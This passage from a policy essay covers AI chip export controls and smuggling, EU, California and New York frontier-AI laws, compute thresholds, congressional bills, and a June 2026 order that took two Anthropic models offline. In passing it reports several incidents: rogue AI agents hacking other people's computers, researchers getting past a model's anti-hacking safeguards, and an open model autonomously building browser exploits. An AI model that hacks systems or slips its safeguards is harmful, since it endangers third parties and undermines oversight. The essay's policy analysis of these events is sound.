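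These safeguards have drawbacks. A regulator that must explain a refusal in court may have to reveal how a model could help an attacker, and a fixed deadline may be too short to test a system that nobody understands well. Export law avoids both problems by giving officials wide discretion and keeping most of their decisions away from judges, but those features made the encryption rules vulnerable when Bernstein sued.

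## Export controls on AI chips: how well a hardware chokepoint holds

Since October 2022 the United States has also used export controls to keep the best AI chips out of China. The controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States. They have also leaked badly, and two administrations have tightened and loosened them by executive decision.

### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, the leading supplier, designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed for the finest circuits. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of this memory, which is in short supply, according to ABC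 News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

A country that loses access to one of these suppliers can't easily replace it. The Chinese company Huawei designs capable AI chips, but it can't buy ASML's best machines, and the controls also restrict its access to foreign memory. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028.

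This concentration is the strongest physical reason to think governments can regulate AI. They don't have to watch every programmer if they can count the chips a few factories make, which are bulky and expensive. But most of these factories are outside the United States. The US government claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology under the foreign direct product rule, and it has relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of their own countries' chipmaking machines. Because the chokepoint is spread over several countries, it works only while their governments cooperate.

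### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, introduced the controls in October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had the same processing speed but exchanged data more slowly, which put them under the second limit.

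In October 2023 BIS closed that loophole by dropping the connection test. It now relied mainly on "total processing performance", which is

trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 under the export rules. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* noted at the time that the press expected updates at least once a year. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it good at running trained models.

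The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the unpublished weights of the largest models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies and allied governments protested, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, so exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

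In April 2025 the same administration had tightened the controls on China by requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales. Three months later it let Nvidia resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). China then restricted imports of the chip.

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Institute for Progress (IFP) quotes him as saying earlier that, apart from the United States, "we will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it and its close relatives were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters.

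The change took effect in January 2026 through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Sellers must show that American customers have enough supply, submit the chips to testing in the United States and check who will use them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule also caps a chip's sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. IFP estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this could allow exports of up to one million chips.

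If companies sold that many, China would gain more computing power than smugglers probably supplied in all the years before. It is unclear how many licensed chips have arrived, since both governments can block a sale. But the president could raise the legal limit this far without asking Congress, because the controls had only ever been agency rules.

### Smuggled chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of "any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an essay first published by Fortune, sets the two statements side by side.

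The most careful public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

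Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing outside China, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the amount each was likely to sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, which is good agreement for such an uncertain subject.

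Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, though, and neither is proven:

- Prosecutors indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. They allege that the employees sent servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025.
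- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

The other cases are much smaller. One defendant's plea deal covered 1,776 H100s, and another case involved a college student with six chips.

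Different kinds of evidence also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified three routes into China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

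Enforcement has to happen before the chips reach China, because selling them there is legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only about 500 to 600 employees in the mid-2020s to license and police American exports of every kind. In 2023, one overseas officer was responsible for checking exports across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses doubt that an agency this short of resources can enforce the conditions on H200 sales either.

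The controls can still help keep a lead despite smuggling on this scale. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A ban on superintelligence would need much tighter enforcement, because the smuggled chips alone could have equipped one frontier laboratory. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025.

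### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also had a mostly legal alternative to smuggling. They could rent American chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet, so the hardware never entered China. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the executive branch acted first.

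The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12 million, summed across linked sites. That equals about 760 H100 chips, which score 15,800 each. A frontier training run uses far more, so a Chinese developer could not rent a large cluster and stay under the limit.

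The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and told BIS to publish it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before. Members of Congress had been accusing the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, of lax enforcement, and this may explain why the White House had others write the rule.

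The early effects look substantial. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them for customers overseas. Some of the delayed business may return if BIS grants licences. Because the rule depends on what the seller knows, a Chinese customer could still try to use a shell company to hide its identity.

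The rule may not last, either. Trump issued it while preparing for another meeting with Xi, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) points out, and their previous summit led to the H200 sales. A president who can offer to relax a control in trade talks has a reason to keep it as an agency rule instead of asking Congress to make it permanent.

### Checking where a chip is

The main proposal against smuggling is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing that nobody has diverted them. One option is a location check, or ping. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round trip sets a maximum distance:

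maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine, or if the owner disconnects the chip. Inspectors could at least investigate chips that stop replying.

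In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

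The bill might not lead to pings at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company that knows the date could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. This is a good objection, and nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for the same reason.

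By 8 December 2026 the House had added the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which also restrict exports of chips or the machines that make them. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed the chip measures the week before. If enacted, these measures would put important parts of the controls into a statute for the first time, and a president can't repeal a statute alone.

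Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass, because it is at the location listed in its paperwork. Nvidia has promised to require cloud companies that rent out its chips to verify each user's identity and location, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026). The company announced this the day before its chief executive began a series of appearances before Congress.

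### How far behind China is

The controls are meant to keep Chinese AI behind American AI, so the obvious measure of success is the gap between the two countries' best models. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight and most of the best American ones are closed, so researchers usually estimate the gap by comparing open models with closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so estimates vary with the date.

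Estimates of the lag also vary with the test. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for GLM-5.3, also a Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since then.

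Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train their models on the questions. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. These estimates also exclude the stronger models that American companies haven't released. The true gap between the best Chinese and American laboratories is therefore probably longer than three months but unlikely to be several years.

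### Have the controls failed?

Critics can point out that after four years of restrictions, China is only months behind and gives its best models away. The British estimates suggest that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, although a shortage of chips ought to hurt more as training runs grow. The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that shutting out Nvidia did what subsidies never could, because it forced Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other local suppliers, who can use the revenue to improve.

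Defenders reply that the controls should be judged against how China would have done if it could buy as many chips as it wanted. Nobody knows how far behind it would be in that case, but it might not be behind at all. Defenders can add that the controls were never fully tested. China bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the 2025 ban, smugglers supplied a large share of the rest, and renting abroad remained mostly legal until November 2026. Huawei's tiny share of production also shows that its extra customers haven't yet solved its manufacturing problem.

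A short lag can also coexist with a severe shortage of chips. Developers can copy much of what the leaders discover by reading their papers, hiring their staff or training on their models' answers, and this takes much less computing power than making the discoveries. The shortage would instead limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. It could help explain why China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, but so could weak demand or low prices.

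Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi. No export rule limits how many chips Amazon can buy, so a lag of a few months depends heavily on skill, effort and what a company chooses to publish, and can't show whether the controls worked. The evidence on computing power is better, and it suggests that the controls made a large difference to how much China has. They have had a much smaller effect so far on what Chinese models can do.

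The lag is so short that if the United States ever stopped developing AI, Chinese developers could take the lead within a few months. This assumes they can innovate with the chips they have, because AI Impacts expects a halt to leave rivals with little to copy.

### Published weights

Chip controls can't stop a model from spreading once its weights are public, and American export law does little to restrict it either. The law generally exempts published information, and the Diffusion Rule's control on weights didn't cover open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Commerce Department used export law against two closed Anthropic models that June, but this was possible only because the company still had the weights and could switch off access.

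The best open-weight models come from China, so American export rules don't apply to their release. Anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* an offline test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help. Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so hardware controls would have to become much stricter to prevent its use.

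### Using the chokepoint at home

C4ADS describes the American interest behind the controls as maintaining a lead. The controls don't limit what an American company may train, and a chip that doesn't go to China may go to an American data centre instead. The H200 rule explicitly gives American customers priority by allowing sales to China only if those customers have enough chips.

A government that wanted to slow the leaders would have to restrict chips at home. That should be easier to enforce than the controls on China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors could visit their American data centres, and courts could fine the companies. But the political resistance would be much greater. The controls on China cost Nvidia some of its foreign sales, and it still won several of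 those sales back. Limits at home would threaten its largest customers as well, and an American president could no longer present the limits as a way to stay ahead of China.

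## Disclosure and risk-management laws in Europe and the United States

Export controls do not restrict what American developers train at home, but the European Union, California and New York have begun to regulate those developers directly. Their laws require companies to assess and manage the risks of their largest models and to report accidents, but do not limit how capable a model may become.

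| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | over 10²⁵ operations | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ |
| Enforcer | European Commission | state attorney general | state attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
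| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The European rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so they cover the American developers. These companies must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model above the compute threshold has it. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

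A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will cross it. The Commission may therefore learn about a large training run before the run finishes. It can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers dangerous, and developers can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless.

Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign. The code largely lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the company must justify its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

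The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to withdraw it from the European market. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission got these powers only on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have fined a frontier developer in the first four months. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

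The EU has already postponed one major part of the AI Act before it took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for frontier models kept their dates, so the delay did little to help anyone build superintelligence.

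### California and New York

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

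A large developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue. But a $1 million penalty is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the largest developers earn many times that.

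The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards called for in its own framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

SB 53 also did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI agents, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents that a company must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so an agent can break into someone else's computers without the company having to report it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake.

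Insiders could fill some of that gap, as they did with the Soviet germ weapons programme. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It may not protect an engineer who discovers a problem by chance. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

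New York's RAISE Act now closely follows SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives companies less time to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What a compliant company may still do

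None of these laws makes a company ask permission before it trains a model. If a developer in California finds that its new model is much better at hacking than the last one, it can publish a report describing the danger and explaining its safeguards, release the model the same day, and then start training a stronger one.

The European Commission has more power because it can remove a model from sale. But it can't stop a company in San Francisco from training that model or using it to build the next one, and the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The American laws cover internal use, but they only require companies to report on it.

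Two state legislatures passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar prohibition and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and cut the fines by 90 percent. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53 also became weaker after technology companies lobbied against it.

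This pattern supports the claim that ordinary politics produces only limits that the industry can accept. But both legislatures were willing to go further, and in each state one official, the governor, prevented it. A governor's opposition is a much smaller obstacle than a political system that can't restrict the industry at all.

The laws that did pass, though, are weak as binding limits. They may have led companies to test more carefully or delay a release to finish the paperwork, but no company is publicly known to have abandoned a model because of them.

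### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. backslashN noted, citing a clarification on Twitter, that this total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

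A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be at five times the European threshold but only half the threshold in California and New York. Its developer would owe every European duty that comes with systemic risk, but neither state would count the model as a frontier model. The developer would not have to publish a report there when it released the model, or tell the state if the model escaped its control and hurt someone. A model below 10²⁵ would also be exempt from the stricter European duties, unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. Kaplan's post says that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, but not how much less.

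Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A commenter replying to backslashN thinks the most capable Claude models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ training operations. If so, Anthropic would still need a framework, but the law's model-specific duties would apply only to its largest models. The company publishes safety reports on its smaller models voluntarily and could legally stop.

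A model's training compute may also be higher under the law than by the company's own count. SB 53 adds the compute used to update a model to the original total, so a series of small updates could eventually push the model over the threshold. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Outsiders can't easily check these totals because neither state requires companies to publish how much compute they used.

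Two years ago the usual worry was that thresholds would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold that would catch every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of regulated models fairly steady but worsen the problem Kaplan revealed. If one company did an enormous training run, the threshold would rise and the rules would no longer cover some smaller models, even if better methods had made those models dangerous.

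When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but on 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticised a proposed federal cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. He said it would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's post four days later made the comparison with leading models much weaker, because most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed cutoff. The concern about smaller developers is stronger, but legislators could address it by combining a low compute threshold with a revenue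 test like California's.

A more thorough remedy would be to regulate what models can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) already advised updating the thresholds over time and combining them with other measures. Anthropic now proposes assessing a finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems the AI does itself. Pretraining alone is a poor guide to capabilities. In Anthropic's own data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capabilities index.

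However, tests of ability have a serious drawback as a legal trigger, because a company can run them only once a model exists, and by then a thief could already steal it. The company can calculate the model's compute before training begins. A sensible law would probably use compute to decide which projects deserve early attention and tests to decide what happens next, with a threshold low enough to include models like most of Anthropic's.

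From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed a larger federal role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a company could do before the government stepped in.

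The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft published in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The 269-page draft would have required audits of four leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would add a federal emergency brake to a system otherwise much like California's. Obernolte has not formally joined her on the revised bill.

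**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator licensed it. Independent organisations would do the testing here too. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could go on sale unless they acted to stop it. The nuclear industry found that needing approval can be a strong restriction when the regulator is slow or demanding. But requiring approval before release would not by itself stop a company from training a more capable model or using it in-house.

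**The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research.

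The MONITOR Act would move from disclosure to control over release, and the SAFE AI Act would extend control to development. No other federal bill in this group could directly slow the arrival of superintelligence. But the SAFE AI Act would permit such limits without requiring them. Officials who wanted American companies to stay ahead of China could choose not to use this power, and a new president could relax a predecessor's limits, as has happened with chip exports.

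Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply until July 2028.

The SAFE AI Act's chances are uncertain. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but President Trump could veto anything they pass without strong Republican support. AI bills have also made little progress recently. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven got through committee in the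 summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Trying to undo the state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. Opponents of regulation have repeatedly tried to get Congress to use it, partly because a single federal statute could override both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year ban on state regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. House Democrats rejected the draft within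 hours. None of the three bills on offer in December would override stronger state laws.

Opinion moved partly because of events over the summer. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer and AI safety organisations in writing to the Senate's leaders. Their letter cited whistleblower accounts and a wave of incidents involving groups of AI agents. The organisations asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, and told Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

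AI companies are still lobbying over the terms. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Companies could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

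Anthropic said that the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. The word "imminent" is a good reason to take that criticism seriously, since a model could give its developer a lead of years in building more dangerous systems without posing an imminent risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic responded to the backlash by promising to revise the draft.

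Companies and investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Campaigning against one sponsor can discourage other legislators from writing similar laws. But Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that Irwin expects election spending on AI to be far higher in 2028 than in the 2026 midterms.

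So far the lobbyists have been more successful at weakening bills than at repealing laws. This suggests that even a modest law is fairly hard to remove once a state has passed it. SB 53 has survived its first year, but it costs companies little. They would have far more reason to fight a law that stopped them from building their best product.

### Disclosure as preparation

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence and give officials practice in checking what companies tell them. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, they may act too late. Supporters of disclosure laws don't claim that disclosure will stop superintelligence. The report accepts that SB 53 should not be the last step, and says that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI that fully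 automates AI research. Several of its contributors have since joined organisations with an interest in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

The American response to Three Mile Island partly supports this argument, because it relied on an agency that already existed. California is slowly building something similar. Its legislature has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the full registry does not have to be running until January 2029.

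California legislators introduced two stricter bills on 7 December 2026. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27 would go much further. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, SB 27 would limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research, make them wait before using a new model for that research, and set minimum spending on safety. State officials could also limit how fast or how far capabilities grow. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have a year earlier, when he would have worried more about officials applying it badly.

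SB 53 may not deserve much of the credit. The rogue agents that alarmed legislators were outside its reporting rules, and Anthropic volunteered the figures on training compute. The models' growing abilities probably did more to change minds than anything companies filed with the state. Still, the law has given legislators definitions they can amend and an office that already receives reports. They may not have long to use them, since Mowshowitz thinks AI could be improving itself within a year.

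## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

California and New York can fine a developer that breaks their disclosure rules, but neither state's law lets officials order it to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the federal government did that without a new statute. The Commerce Department applied export law, which it had been using to keep chips out of China, to two Anthropic models. The company switched both off for every customer the same evening, and the department fully lifted the controls 18 days later.

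### A review that companies could decline

Ten days earlier, President Trump had promised not to license AI models. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

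Trump explicitly ruled out using that part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the review could therefore miss important models if major developers declined to take part.

### Friday 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a limited group of customers could use, but with extra safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of those safeguards, and Amazon told the government.

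The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A company source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

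Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

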